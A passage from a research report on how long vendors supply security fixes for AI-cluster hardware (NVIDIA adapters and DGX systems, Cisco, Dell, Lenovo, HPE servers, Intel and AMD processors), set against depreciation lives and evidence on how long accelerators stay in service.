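| ConnectX-6 | 20.43.8004 | February 2026 | Long-term, from 2024 |
| ConnectX-7 | 28.49.1014 | June 2026 | General |

NVIDIA calls the ConnectX-4 release "general", but the number 28 shows that the family stopped advancing long ago. Of the adapter families in this table, only ConnectX-7 was still getting current firmware (NVIDIA, *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes*, 2026). The other three were in a maintenance period of unknown length.

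### The network of the A100 era

ConnectX-6 adapters and Quantum switches matter more for today's valuable weights than the EDR equipment does, because many A100s are still in use. Both products are in NVIDIA's October 2023 long-term line, and neither is in the October 2025 one. From this alone, an owner might conclude that firmware support for both ended when the older line reached three years. The October 2025 list is also easy to misread because it includes the ConnectX-6 Dx, Lx and DE, which are different products from the plain ConnectX-6.

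ConnectX-6 has a separate long-term firmware, which the October 2025 notes for the newer Quantum-2 switch list among the versions NVIDIA tested with that switch (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA's *ConnectX 6 Family Firmware Release Notes* (2026) place this firmware in a line that began in 2024 and was updated in February 2026. Three years of support from 2024 would end in 2027, before the end date of the R580 driver that also runs on the A100. NVIDIA may extend the line, as it did for ConnectX-5, or start another.

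The Quantum switch also has newer long-term firmware. NVIDIA (2025) released version 27.2014.2428 on 8 July 2025. It fixed bugs, added no features, and was still the current version in June 2026. In the older October 2023 line, the switch's firmware also did not change between the updates of June 2025 and January 2026. Quantum owners therefore went about 11 months without new firmware on either line, while ConnectX-6 owners received several releases.

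As with the unchanged PCIe switch firmware in the DGX B200, the dates alone don't show whether NVIDIA had nothing to fix or is slowing its support for Quantum. The support contract doesn't resolve this either, because it sets targets for responding to customers but not for releasing fixes.

The QM8700 is a "managed" Quantum switch that runs an operating system called MLNX-OS, which received an update in its October 2023 release line in January 2026. The QM8790 is "unmanaged" and has only firmware. This gives an attacker less software to exploit, but NVIDIA's software support covers only the firmware, which had not changed.

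NVIDIA was still offering contractual support for HDR equipment in June 2025. The support packages it published that month (NVIDIA, 2025) cover the QM8700, the larger CS8500 and every ConnectX generation from 4 to 8, with both replacement hardware and software support. The list omits the QM8790 but includes its NDR successor, the QM9790. The omission may be a mistake, but owners of QM8790s have good reason to ask whether their switches are covered.

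NVIDIA had not stopped selling the switches either. NVIDIA's *QM87xx 1U HDR 200Gb/s InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual* lists both models as "Mass Production", and a 2026 Lenovo Press product guide still includes them. Service Express' lifecycle database entry, *MELLANOX QM8700 40-PORT 200GBE HDR EDGE SWITCH*, marks the QM8700 as supported and gives no end date.

If the Quantum switches are still on sale, the five years of support that follow the last order have not begun. If NVIDIA took its last order on 31 December 2026, support would run to the end of 2031, and a switch bought with a set of A100s in mid-2021 would have been supported for more than ten years. On paper, the switches could easily outlast the accelerators they connect.

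NVIDIA has discontinued some ConnectX-6 cards ahead of the rest of the family. Its notice setting last orders for 31 October 2021 included certain ConnectX-6 models. If their five years are counted from last orders, they ended on 31 October 2026. In January 2022, NVIDIA (2022) announced the end of more ConnectX-6 models because of low demand, but said it would keep selling the rest. The next ConnectX-6 update may omit these discontinued cards, just as the ConnectX-4 update omitted the MCX455A-ECAT.

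An inventory that lists only "ConnectX-6" doesn't distinguish these cards from supported ones. It needs the full part numbers and the last order date for each. Collecting these is tedious in a cluster with thousands of adapters, although a large operator probably bought them in a few big batches of identical parts.

### Arista and Cisco

Many AI clusters use Ethernet, the ordinary standard for data-centre networks, instead of InfiniBand for some or all of their traffic. Arista and Cisco, two large makers of Ethernet switches, specify a separate period for software fixes, which NVIDIA does not.

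Arista's *Five Year End of Life Policy* provides technical help and replacement hardware for up to five years after end of sale, but software fixes for only three. Arista's *End of Sale* page says this policy covers most of its products. For selected and older products, Arista offers three years of support with two years of software fixes.

After the fixes end, Arista will make "commercially reasonable efforts" to help customers "mitigate" critical flaws that it has identified. A mitigation may be only a workaround, such as turning off the affected function. An earlier version of the shorter policy, online in January 2025, promised fixes for critical flaws until end of life. A customer who bought a switch under that wording may still be counting on fixes that Arista no longer promises.

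Cisco's general policy is similar, with three years of software fixes and five of hardware support. Its notices are more useful than NVIDIA's because they have a separate entry for the last date on which Cisco may release software maintenance for the particular product. Cisco (2026) announced on 28 January that it would discontinue its CQ211L01 switch, with last orders on 29 July and last shipments on 27 October. Under the general policy, software fixes would end about three years after last orders, so the final unit shipped would get about two years and nine months of fixes.

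A careful buyer can avoid ordering a switch that its maker has already announced it will discontinue. Nobody can avoid an announcement that comes the day after delivery. The support left in that case depends on the length of the notice period as well as the years of fixes:

| Product | Announcement to last orders | Fixes after last orders | Fixes for a switch or adapter delivered just before the announcement |
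|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2022 notice | 12 months | 5 years, if fixes last as long as service | 6 years |
| Arista, most products | 6 months | 3 years | 3½ years |
| Arista, selected and older products | 6 months | 2 years | 2½ years |
| Cisco, CQ211L01 | 6 months | 3 years | 3½ years |

On these terms, NVIDIA's network equipment is the easiest to keep fully supported for six years, provided NVIDIA keeps releasing fixes throughout the service period, as it did for most ConnectX-4 cards. Even an Arista or Cisco buyer who had no warning could go without ordinary software fixes for two and a half years or more of a six-year service life. A spare-parts contract could cover at most two of those years.

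### Cumulus Linux and SONiC

Some Ethernet switches can run an operating system that doesn't come from the hardware's maker, so the owner has to track separate support periods for the hardware and the software. Cumulus Linux, which NVIDIA maintains, runs on NVIDIA switches and has also run on some switches from other companies. Many vendors and large operators use SONiC, an open-source system.

NVIDIA's *Hardware Support Policy* for Cumulus ties support to software versions instead of a number of years. For example, if a manufacturer announces a switch's end of sale while version 3.3.1 is current, NVIDIA supports Cumulus on that switch until extended support for the version 3 series ends. A switch whose end of sale is announced just before a new major version appears could therefore lose support much earlier than one whose end of sale is announced a month later.

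NVIDIA can also end support for a whole class of hardware. Its general guide says that support for the Cumulus operating system on other companies' switches with Broadcom chips would run only through December 2025. After that date, the manufacturer could still support a switch while NVIDIA no longer supported the operating system on it. Moving to another operating system would solve the problem without new hardware, but doing so on every switch in a working cluster is a large job.

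A capable owner can keep repairing SONiC after any vendor's support ends, though not the firmware beneath it. NVIDIA supports only the interfaces between SONiC and NVIDIA's switch hardware, so the owner must look elsewhere for help with the rest of the operating system.

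## Vendor documents on server boards, management controllers and processors

NVIDIA sells its accelerators in its own DGX servers and to companies such as Dell, Lenovo and Cisco, which build servers around them. The owner of an H100 gets driver fixes from NVIDIA, but the company that built the server normally supplies fixes for the rest of it. These cover the BIOS, the BMC and *microcode*, the low-level code inside a processor, which the processor's maker can update to correct some design errors.

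### Who supplies the fixes

Processor fixes usually reach owners through the server maker, which tests each fix from Intel or AMD and builds it into a new BIOS for each of its boards. In its February 2026 bulletin on server processors, AMD (2026) lists the dates on which it sent each fix to server makers, and tells owners to get the BIOS update from their server maker. Most of those dates are eight weeks to 14 months before AMD disclosed the flaws, so a prompt server maker could have had an update ready on the day of disclosure. A maker that had stopped supporting the board would not have produced an update, even though AMD had supplied the fix.

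Owners can sometimes avoid this step, because an operating system can load some microcode itself. But several fixes in AMD's bulletin exist only as firmware that the server maker has to build into a BIOS.

BMC fixes also come from the server maker. Dell's support page for the XE9680L, a GPU server, lists fixes dated July 2026 for several flaws in iDRAC9, a version of Dell's BMC. NVIDIA refers owners of other companies' products to those companies, so it does not take over the fixes if another server maker stops issuing them.

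A GPU server therefore has several end-of-support dates. The earliest matters most, because after it the server contains a part that nobody is obliged to fix, and an attacker may need only one flaw. The risk is greatest when that part is the BIOS or BMC, which can control the whole server, and lower when it is a power supply.

### Cisco's two GPU server notices

Cisco publishes a full set of end-of-life dates for its eight-GPU server, the UCS C885A M8. Cisco (2025) covers the H100 version, and Cisco (2026) covers the H200 and AMD MI300X versions.

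| Milestone | H100 version | H200 and MI300X versions |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 24 April 2025 | 25 May 2026 |
| Last orders | 19 July 2025 | 25 June 2026 |
| Last shipments | 19 October 2025 | 23 September 2026 |
| End of routine bug fixes | 19 July 2026 | 25 June 2027 |
| End of security fixes | 31 July 2030 | 24 June 2029 |
| End of service life | 31 July 2030 | 30 June 2029 |

The newer versions lose security fixes 13 months before the older H100 version. Cisco gives the H100 version five years of fixes after last orders and the newer ones only three, and doesn't explain the difference. In 2025 it had recommended the H200 and MI300X versions as replacements for the H100 version, so customers who followed that advice got the shorter support period.

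The last H100 server that Cisco shipped will get about four years and nine months of security fixes. If its owner runs it for six years, it will be unsupported for about the final 15 months. The last H200 server will get two years and nine months of fixes, so it will be unsupported for more than half of a six-year life. A customer who took delivery the day before the 2026 announcement will get about three years and one month.

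These dates probably also apply to the BMC, because both notices withdraw the server's DC-SCM, a removable card that carries the BMC in servers of this design. Neither notice mentions BMC firmware by name.

Cisco also set a deadline of 19 July 2026 for buying a new support contract for an H100 server. Owners who already have a contract can renew it until October 2029. Anyone who buys one of these servers second-hand today is too late to get a new contract, even though security fixes will continue for more than three and a half years.

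### Dell, Lenovo and HPE

Dell gives much less information. In the Dell forum thread *PowerEdge server's End of Life and End of Support Life*, eunmoo (2023) asked for the end dates of seven server models. A moderator replied that Dell had no documented dates and that support usually lasts five to seven years, depending on hardware availability. Other moderators repeated this until at least July 2025. In *PowerEdge XR12 Rack Server*, MarineTeam (2025) was told that Dell no longer provides end dates by model and that they are specific to each server.

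It isn't clear when the five to seven years begin. One moderator said they were based on the warranty, which would suggest they start at purchase. Another, replying to a customer whose R720 had been under contract until July 2022, said that standard support for the R720 had ended in 2018. If a GPU server is planned to last six years, seven years of support would cover its last year, but five would not.

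Dell's figures also describe support in general, which may not include security fixes. After seven years Dell offers "Post Standard Support", which a Dell moderator described as "just hardware swaps". In November 2025 a customer pointed out that people who ask about support often want to know when security patches will stop. The customer was helping a business qualify for Cyber Essentials, a British security certificate, and needed to know whether Dell was still patching the R730. Dell's moderator replied that technical support had no public information about that.

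The customer's complaint seems fair, because an owner can't plan around support of unknown length. Dell may well patch its servers for a long time, though, and the iDRAC9 fixes show that it was still repairing the BMC on a recent GPU server in mid-2026.

Lenovo announces the end of service for groups of products and has a public page for looking up the dates. It does not post planned dates there, so customers who need them have to ask its sales staff. Lenovo's product guides mark two of its GPU servers as withdrawn from marketing: a machine of the A100 generation (*ThinkSystem SR670 V2 Server*) and a newer model for generative AI (*ThinkSystem SR685a V3 Server*). Owners can infer from this that the support period is running down, but not when it ends.

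The evidence on HPE is a second-hand report from NVIDIA's forum. In the thread *Where I can find the product support lifecycle of V100 & A100?*, a poster named Edwin wrote that, according to HPE, GPUs follow its usual hardware support cycle of at least five years, after which support may be limited. Like Dell's figure, this describes hardware support and gives no date for the end of security fixes. HPE may give its customers more precise terms.

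### NVIDIA's DGX servers

NVIDIA makes both the accelerators and the server in a DGX. According to its March 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA includes three years of support for the hardware, operating system and firmware with each new machine. It also sells initial contracts of four or five years, and customers can renew when these expire. An owner who plans to run a DGX for six years therefore has to renew at least once, and usually won't know when buying it whether NVIDIA will still offer support at renewal.

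The contract matters for security because DGX owners get new firmware through it. In a datasheet, NVIDIA (2020) reserved the latest operating system, drivers and firmware for contract customers. The 2026 datasheet still lists access to new operating systems and firmware as a benefit of the contract. An owner who lets the contract lapse could therefore be left with old BMC firmware while NVIDIA is still fixing it for others.

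Some of the support terms are weaker than the datasheet suggests. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), support starts when the machine ships and, as with NVIDIA's network equipment, ends if the machine passes to another owner. NVIDIA excludes software that it supplied but did not develop, for which it offers only "input" on known bugs, with "no commitment to fixes". Its datasheet counts firmware as software, so on a strict reading NVIDIA may not owe the owner a fix for a flaw in the firmware of another company's part, such as a Broadcom PCIe switch. In practice, NVIDIA does include such firmware in its updates.

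End dates for the machines themselves are hard to find. *The Universal System for AI Infrastructure*, a page from the reseller Microway, gives 31 January 2024 as the last date to buy a DGX A100. If NVIDIA's usual five years of service apply, support will end in January 2029. A machine bought on the last day and run for six years would be unsupported for about the final year.

Other servers with the same chip can have later deadlines. *NVIDIA HGX A100 4-GPU 80GB, NVIDIA PCIe A100 80GB CoWoS HBM2*, a notice from the smaller server maker One Stop Systems, sets last orders for April 2024 and final shipments for the end of that year. So knowing that a cluster contains A100s is not enough to work out when support for its boards ends.

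For the V100 machines, Park Place Technologies' *NVIDIA End Of Life List* gives 25 June 2023 as the end of service life for versions of both the DGX-1 and the DGX-2. No NVIDIA document confirms this. *NVIDIA DGX-2 Artificial Intelligence System*, from Service Express, which has since merged with Park Place, lists the DGX-2's date as "Date Not Published". The 2023 date also fits poorly with the five-year rule, which would put the end of sale in June 2018, only months after NVIDIA announced the DGX-2. NVIDIA allows exceptions to the rule, so the date could still be right, but it is too uncertain to use in a fleet estimate.

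### The DGX operating system

Most DGX machines run DGX OS, NVIDIA's version of Ubuntu Linux. According to NVIDIA's *Release Guidance*, each major version gets new releases about twice a year for two years, followed by updates "for the remainder of the supported duration". NVIDIA doesn't say how long that is. On its documentation site, NVIDIA lists versions 5 to 8 as current and version 4 as past the end of support, but gives no end dates.

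The lists of supported hardware in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for DGX OS 5, DGX OS 7 and DGX OS 8 (August 2026) are more useful.

| Machine | DGX OS 5 | DGX OS 7 | DGX OS 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 and DGX-2 (V100) | Yes | No, support ended August 2025 | No |
| DGX Station A100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DGX A100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DGX H100 | No | Yes | Yes |

The DGX Station A100 workstation has the same type of chip as the DGX A100 server, but only the server can move to the newest version. Here too, support depends on both the machine and the accelerator.

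Owners of a DGX-1 or DGX-2 can stay on DGX OS 5. In October 2025, more than two years after the machines' supposed end of service in 2023, NVIDIA still listed both as supported and offered the R580 driver for DGX OS 5. The 2023 date could still be right, because NVIDIA could stop servicing the hardware and continue to publish software for it.

The operating system can be current while other parts are out of date. DGX OS 5.6, for example, installs the now unsupported R535 driver by default. Upgrading DGX OS normally leaves a machine on its existing driver branch. NVIDIA tells owners with R570 or older, in the notes for version 7, to change to R580 manually.

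The network firmware on V100 machines is a clearer case of neglect. In its October 2025 notes for DGX OS 5, NVIDIA lists firmware 12.28.2006 for the ConnectX-4 cards in these machines, a version it was already supplying in December 2020. An owner who followed the DGX notes would have missed the ConnectX-4 security update of September 2025, even though NVIDIA makes both the server and the card and publishes the documents for each.

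The A100 machines are in a better position. The DGX OS 8 notes list firmware release 26.2.1 for the DGX A100 and 26.07.2 for the DGX H100. If the numbers stand for year and month, as they do for the DGX B200, NVIDIA updated the A100's firmware about six months before publishing the notes. The H100's update was more recent, but the gap is not evidence that support for the A100 is ending.

### Intel's dates for processor updates

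Intel publishes an end date for servicing most of its older processors and reserves the right to change these dates. Until then, it provides functional and security updates to everyone, which it calls baseline servicing. Afterwards, Intel may continue updates for customers who sign an extended agreement, and some owners may be able to get those later fixes through their server maker.

The four main generations of server processor used alongside V100s and A100s show a regular pattern:

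| Intel processor | Launch | End of baseline updates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon E5 v4 | March 2016 | June 2022 | 6¼ |
| First-generation Xeon Scalable | July 2017 | December 2023 | 6½ |
| Second generation | April 2019 | June 2025 | 6¼ |
| Third generation (Ice Lake) | April 2021 | June 2027 | 6¼ |

The six-year update period starts around the processor's launch, so a server bought two years after launch gets a little over four years of updates, which is too short for a machine with a six-year life. Updates for the Ice Lake processors in a Lenovo SR670 V2 will end in June 2027, a year before NVIDIA stops fixing the R580 driver for the A100s in the same machine.

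Intel's list does not include fourth-generation or newer Xeons, so the processors in a DGX H100 have no published end date for baseline updates. Intel launched the fourth generation in January 2023. If it keeps to the pattern, baseline updates will end between early and mid-2029, and a DGX H100 that entered service in early 2024 would lose them after a little more than five years.

The DGX-2 shows how far apart the dates for one machine can be. It uses the Xeon 8168, a first-generation Scalable processor.

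| Part of a DGX-2 | End of security fixes |
|---|---|
| GPU driver (R580) | June 2028 |
| DGX OS 5 | No date published |
| Processor microcode | December 2023, unless extended by agreement |
| Board and BMC firmware | No confirmed date |

The processors in a DGX-2 have been unsupported since the start of 2024, unless NVIDIA has an extended agreement with Intel that covers the machine. Support for its GPU driver will end four and a half years after the processors' end-of-updates date. The gap is six years for the DGX-1, whose E5 v4 processors reached that date in June 2022.

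### AMD's undated policy

AMD gives no such dates. Its *Support policy*, which covers both EPYC server processors and Instinct accelerators, promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to provide security support until the end of a product's support term. A contract, licence or warranty may define that term. The policy adds that AMD may not support every component for the whole term, and that some solutions may be available only in newer products.

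The February 2026 bulletin includes a flaw that AMD fixed only on newer processors. CVE-2025-52533, rated 8.7 out of 10, could let an attacker who already has high privileges switch on a debugging interface in the chip and perhaps read or alter data. AMD sent server makers a fix for the EPYC 7003 series in January 2025 but lists "No fix planned" for the older 7001 and 7002 series.

*NVIDIA DGX Systems Support*, a page from the reseller Scan, lists two EPYC 7742 processors in the DGX A100, a common AI server. The EPYC 7742 belongs to the 7002 series, so a DGX A100 has a known processor flaw that AMD does not intend to fix, even with the newest DGX OS and a current GPU driver.

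AMD explains the omission by saying that an attacker would already need the highest level of access to the operating system and administrator access to the BMC, and would gain nothing further by using the debugging interface on the older chips. Those chips lack SEV-SNP, a feature that protects virtual machines from whoever controls the server. If AMD is right, the missing fix matters very little to a DGX A100 owner. The lack of SEV-SNP is a larger disadvantage, and no update can add it.

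AMD's record on older server chips is otherwise good. The same bulletin lists a July 2025 fix for another serious flaw (rated 7.1) on the 7001 series, eight years after AMD launched the series and about five weeks before the matching fix for the 7003. AMD's fixes for a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode also cover the 7001 series. When AMD declined to fix some older desktop chips because they were "outside our software support window", it still provided fixes for every generation of EPYC, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD won't patch all chips affected by severe data theft vulnerability*.

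Judging by past behaviour, EPYC owners may get fixes for longer than Xeon owners. But Xeon owners usually have an end-of-support date to plan around, while AMD could end support for the 7002 series without breaking any public promise.

### Missing end dates

Most of these companies publish some information about support, but often too late to help a buyer:

| Company | How an owner can learn the end date |
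|---|---|
| Cisco | From a public notice, once it announces the end of sale |
| Lenovo | From a public page after the announcement, or earlier from sales staff |
| Dell | For an individual server only, with no public date for security patches |
| NVIDIA (DGX) | By estimating from the end of sale, or by asking NVIDIA |
| Intel | From a public list, which omits the newest server processors |
| AMD | No public dates by product |

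Third-party databases largely depend on the same vendors, so they don't solve the problem. Eight consecutive entries in Service Express' list of Lenovo products have neither an end-of-sale nor an end-of-service date.

Published end dates are least complete for new equipment, which is where a developer is likely to keep its most valuable weights. Cisco gave no end date for its H200 server until a month before the last order date, and Intel gives none for the processors in a DGX H100.

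These documents don't support a reliable ranking of the server makers. Cisco's three years of fixes for the H200 server look poor partly because its dates are public, and Dell's support for a similar machine could be longer or shorter. The documents do show that an owner can't assume six years of board and BMC fixes from any of these companies without getting a date in writing.

Missing dates also make any count of unsupported equipment uncertain. If an operator has 100 servers and can confirm only that 20 are supported and 10 are not, the unsupported share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, because the other 70 have no published date. Many inventory tools may default to the lowest figure by counting the unknown servers as supported, since they raise an alert only when a recorded date has passed.

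## Accounts and operating records on how long accelerators run

The six-year service life in the examples above is close to the figure that large cloud companies use in their accounts. That figure is a forecast, and a company can retire a machine earlier or keep running it after writing off its whole cost. Contracts, withdrawal dates and the equipment that owners still run are better evidence of how long machines run, but there is much less of it.

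### Depreciation lives

Suppose a company buys a server for $300,000 and expects to use it for six years and then get nothing for it. It records a cost of $50,000 a year. If it expects only five years of use, it records $60,000 a year. A longer depreciation life therefore raises profit in the early years, even though the server is the same.

Four of the largest buyers of AI hardware use these lives:

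| Company | Servers and network equipment | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | Cut some equipment from six years to five in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Lengthened in recent years |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four years to six in fiscal 2023 |
| Meta | 5½ years for most equipment | Raised most equipment to 5½ years in January 2025 |

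Amazon (2026) and Alphabet, Google's parent company, publish their figures in their annual reports for 2025. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, quotes Microsoft's filings. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that Microsoft also announced a longer life in July 2026, from 15 years to 25, but for data centres and office buildings.

None of these companies gives a separate useful life for accelerators. Alphabet bases its figure partly on "planned use and utilization", so it reflects the company's plans as well as how long the hardware can last.

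Amazon has changed its figures the most. According to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon raised the useful life of its servers from four years to five in January 2022, and that of its networking equipment from five to six, citing improvements in its hardware, software and data-centre designs. It raised servers to six years in January 2024. A year later it cut some servers and networking equipment back to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Amazon did not identify the equipment affected by the cut, but its reason suggests that AI servers were a large part of it.

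Meta lengthened most of its depreciation periods in the same month that Amazon shortened some of its own. Hudson Labs reports that the change reduced Meta's depreciation for 2025 by $2.92 billion. Both companies buy similar equipment, so the difference probably reflects their plans more than how fast the hardware wears out.

Until 2024, Amazon expected to keep its network equipment a year longer than its servers. For security, it would be better to replace Arista or Cisco switches before the servers, because both vendors usually stop issuing software fixes three years after end of sale.

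A single useful life for a whole class of equipment can hide such differences. Cooper (2026) explains in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article for investors, that international accounting rules require companies to depreciate the significant parts of an asset separately, while US rules do not. An American company could plan to replace a cluster's accelerators after four years and keep its cables and switches for eight, but outsiders would see only one average figure.

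### The $176 billion dispute

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their equipment would last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. This is also a forecast, based on the assumption that the equipment will lose its value sooner than the companies expect, not on a count of machines they have removed.

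Cooper doubts that the depreciation lives are unreasonable, partly because two companies can use the same machine for different periods. A company that sells its $300,000 server for $150,000 after three years records a cost of $50,000 a year, the same as a company that keeps the server for six years and gets nothing for it. The server that was sold might also run for six years, the last three with a second owner, so a short depreciation life is not evidence of a short service life.

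Cooper also argues that mistakes eventually become visible, because a company that retires equipment early has to write off the remaining cost. Amazon recorded about $920 million of such charges and related costs when it shortened its equipment lives. This is the best evidence in the dispute of actual use, because Amazon had decided to take equipment out of service. But the total doesn't show how many machines it retired, how old they were or whether they contained accelerators.

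Accounts show long use much less clearly than early retirement. If the owner of the $300,000 server scraps it after five of its planned six years, the owner has to write off the remaining $50,000. If the server runs for nine years, the owner records no depreciation in the last three, because no cost remains. The figures that Burry and Cooper disagree about therefore give little indication of how many old servers are still working.

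### CoreWeave's A100 contract

CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has given one of the few public examples of long use. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 11 August, its chief financial officer said the company had recently signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. NVIDIA introduced the A100 in 2020, so the chip model will be about nine years old by then.

The machines themselves may be younger. CoreWeave did not say when it installed them, and server makers were still shipping A100s in 2024. Their age at the start of 2029 depends on when they entered service:

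| Entered service | Age at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020, soon after launch | 8½ years |
| August 2021, followed by a full five-year first contract | Almost 7½ years |
| End of 2024, among the last shipments | 4 years |

The middle case seems the most natural reading, because the officer used the contract as an example of what happens when older equipment reaches the end of its first contract, and said five years was typical for CoreWeave. But some of CoreWeave's early contracts may have been shorter, so an age of six or seven years is also possible.

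CoreWeave had an obvious reason to tell investors about this contract, and it did not say how many GPUs it covered. It also said only a very limited part of its fleet was coming up for renewal. Even so, the signed contract is better evidence than a depreciation life, because a customer has agreed to pay for the machines until 2029.

The contract also runs past several support dates in the vendors' documents. Fixes for the R580 driver end in June 2028, so CoreWeave will need NVIDIA to support the A100 in a later branch, which NVIDIA probably will. Baseline updates for Intel's Ice Lake processors end in June 2027. If the servers use those processors, the customer would be renting machines with unsupported processors for at least the last 18 months of the contract, unless the server maker has an extended agreement with Intel.

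### Old GPUs in clouds and private fleets

Cloud companies announce when they will stop renting out a particular GPU. Google Cloud plans to withdraw the P4 and T4 in August 2027, almost eleven years after NVIDIA launched the P4 and almost nine after it launched the T4. Both are small, low-power cards for running models, and they are cheap to keep in service. Their long lives are weak evidence of how long servers with eight large GPUs will stay in use, because those servers need far more power and cooling.

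The same chip can also last longer in one cloud than in another. *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, says that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure had dropped server GPUs that were about ten years old, while AWS had not. NVIDIA's K80, from 2014, fits that description. Differences in demand or in the need for space seem a likelier explanation than wear, which would presumably have forced AWS to drop the GPUs at about the same time.

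Withdrawal dates can overstate or understate service life. A cloud company may have removed most of the cards well before the final date, as they failed or customers moved away. It may keep some for its own work after that date, or sell them.

NVIDIA shipped the last V100s in January 2022, so nearly all of those in use in December 2026 must be close to five years old or older. PyTorch's maintainers kept a separate build for V100 owners in 2026, which suggests that a fair number were still running. Any still in use when driver fixes end in June 2028 will be at least six years old, apart from units that spent a long time in storage.

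Private owners also keep older chips. The financial company that posted its driver inventory on NVIDIA's forum had 32 A100s and 12 H100s. It didn't give the chips' ages, but in 2026 it was asking how to patch the A100s, and nothing in its post suggested it was about to replace them.

### Physical failure

Accelerators might wear out before vendor support ends. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a claim that a data-centre GPU typically survives one or two years, and three at most, when it is busy 60 to 70% of the time. An investor posted the claim on social media and attributed it to an AI architect at Alphabet. Tom's Hardware could not verify the architect's identity, and its report gives no count of failed GPUs.

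If half of all GPUs failed every two years, only one in eight would survive for six. An owner who wanted to keep 1,000 GPUs running would have to replace about 350 a year, or more than 2,000 over six years. CoreWeave could hardly promise A100s until 2029 at that failure rate, because servers with the chip are no longer on general sale and it would need an enormous stock of spares. The contract is therefore hard to reconcile with a normal life of one to three years, although failure rates may be higher in hotter or busier clusters, and H100s may wear differently from A100s.

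Calculating a replacement rate requires knowing how many GPUs were in service, for how long, and how many the operator permanently removed. Error counts don't give this rate, because a GPU can recover from many errors after a reset. Counts of interrupted training jobs, such as the one Meta published for its Llama 3 model, don't give it either.

Training a large model uses thousands of GPUs, and all of them must finish each step before the next begins, so one fault can stop the whole job. The fault may be in a GPU, a network cable, a server's memory or the software. Often the operator resets or repairs the machine and returns the same GPU to service.

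Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 300 interruptions in 60 days. GPUs cause 150 of them, and the operator replaces 30 GPUs as a result:

| What someone counts as a failure | Events in 60 days | Apparent annual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every interruption | 300 | 18% |
| Interruptions that a GPU caused | 150 | 9% |
| GPUs replaced | 30 | 1.8% |

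Only the last row shows the rate at which the operator uses up GPUs. That rate could be too low, because GPUs can also fail in tests or while idle, without interrupting a job.

Even if GPUs failed often, the rest of the cluster would still age. Operators normally install a replacement GPU in the same server, with the same BMC, processors and network adapters. After several years of repairs, a server can contain GPUs much newer than the board beneath them. An operator who judged the server's age by its GPUs would then underestimate the age of the parts most likely to have lost support.

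### Why owners keep old chips

The decision to keep a server that is already paid for depends on whether the rent, or the value of the owner's own work on the machine, exceeds the cost of running it. The purchase price no longer matters. If power or space is scarce, the owner also has to consider what a newer server could earn in its place.

The following figures are invented. They are based on servers with eight GPUs each and electricity at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Customers rent the GPUs for 80% of the year, at $1 an hour for each old GPU and $4 for each new one.

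| | Old server | New server |
|---|---|---|
| Power, including cooling | 8 kW | 16 kW |
| Annual rent | $56,000 | $224,000 |
| Electricity | $5,600 | $11,200 |
| Repairs, space and staff | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Purchase cost per year, over five years | Already paid | $90,000 |
| Annual surplus | $40,400 | $107,800 |

The old server is well worth keeping if the owner has spare power, because its rental price would have to fall by 72% before the server lost money. But two old servers use as much power as one new server and together earn $80,800, while the new one earns $107,800. An owner short of power should therefore replace them if it can get the new machine.

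In 2026 CoreWeave said that its older GPUs were largely sold out and that new capacity was in short supply. It raised prices by about 25% across its products in July. Its chief executive said that older generations were renting for at least as much as they had "years ago", while its chief financial officer compared rents only with those of about a year earlier. By either comparison, rents for older chips had not fallen sharply as newer ones arrived.

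CoreWeave also has a financial reason to keep its machines in use for a long time. It expects the first contract on a cluster to repay the debt and earn a profit, so nearly all the income from a renewal, after running costs, is additional profit. It does not have to retire the machines when the contract ends, and can offer them to another customer or use them in its own service for running models.

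If new accelerators became plentiful, customers would pay less for old ones, and a company with limited power would have more reason to remove them. The A100 contract shows what one customer would pay during a shortage, so it is not a reliable guide to what customers will pay for H100s in 2031.

The costs in the table are the same whether or not the machine still receives security fixes, so an owner who looks only at these figures will keep an unsupported server for as long as it earns a surplus.

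### What old accelerators do

The work an old chip does affects how much its lack of support matters. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* describes a typical sequence in which the newest chips train models for a year or two, run finished models in their third and fourth years, and later do less demanding work. This is the analysts' general picture and not a measurement of particular fleets, but it fits CoreWeave's account of using GPUs from expired contracts to run models.

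A machine moved from training to running models still holds model weights in GPU memory, so it may be no less sensitive than before. Some of CoreWeave's customers run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so there is little to steal. Others run models they have tuned themselves, and those weights may be secret and valuable. Old accelerators are less likely to hold a leading developer's best model, but age alone is not a reason to leave them out of an estimate of clusters that hold model weights.

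### Second owners

A machine that is sold can keep running after it leaves the first owner's accounts. It is hard to say how often large accelerators are resold. When Trail of Bits asked what had become of ten-year-old server GPUs, nobody it asked could explain. High rental prices probably reduce the number of accelerators for sale, since a cloud company can earn more by keeping them.

NVIDIA's support contracts end when the equipment changes owners, so the buyer of a used machine gets weaker support than the seller had. The buyer of a used DGX A100, for example, can still install current GPU drivers but may not get new BMC and BIOS firmware without a contract.

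Anyone who now buys a used Cisco H100 server has a similar problem, because the deadline for new support contracts has passed. An inventory based on the vendor's dates would list the machine as supported until July 2030, even if its owner could not obtain the fixes.

Many second owners are probably universities, smaller companies and hobbyists, whose models are less valuable than the first owners'. If so, resale increases the amount of poorly supported equipment more than it increases the risk of losing the most important weights.

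### A realistic service life

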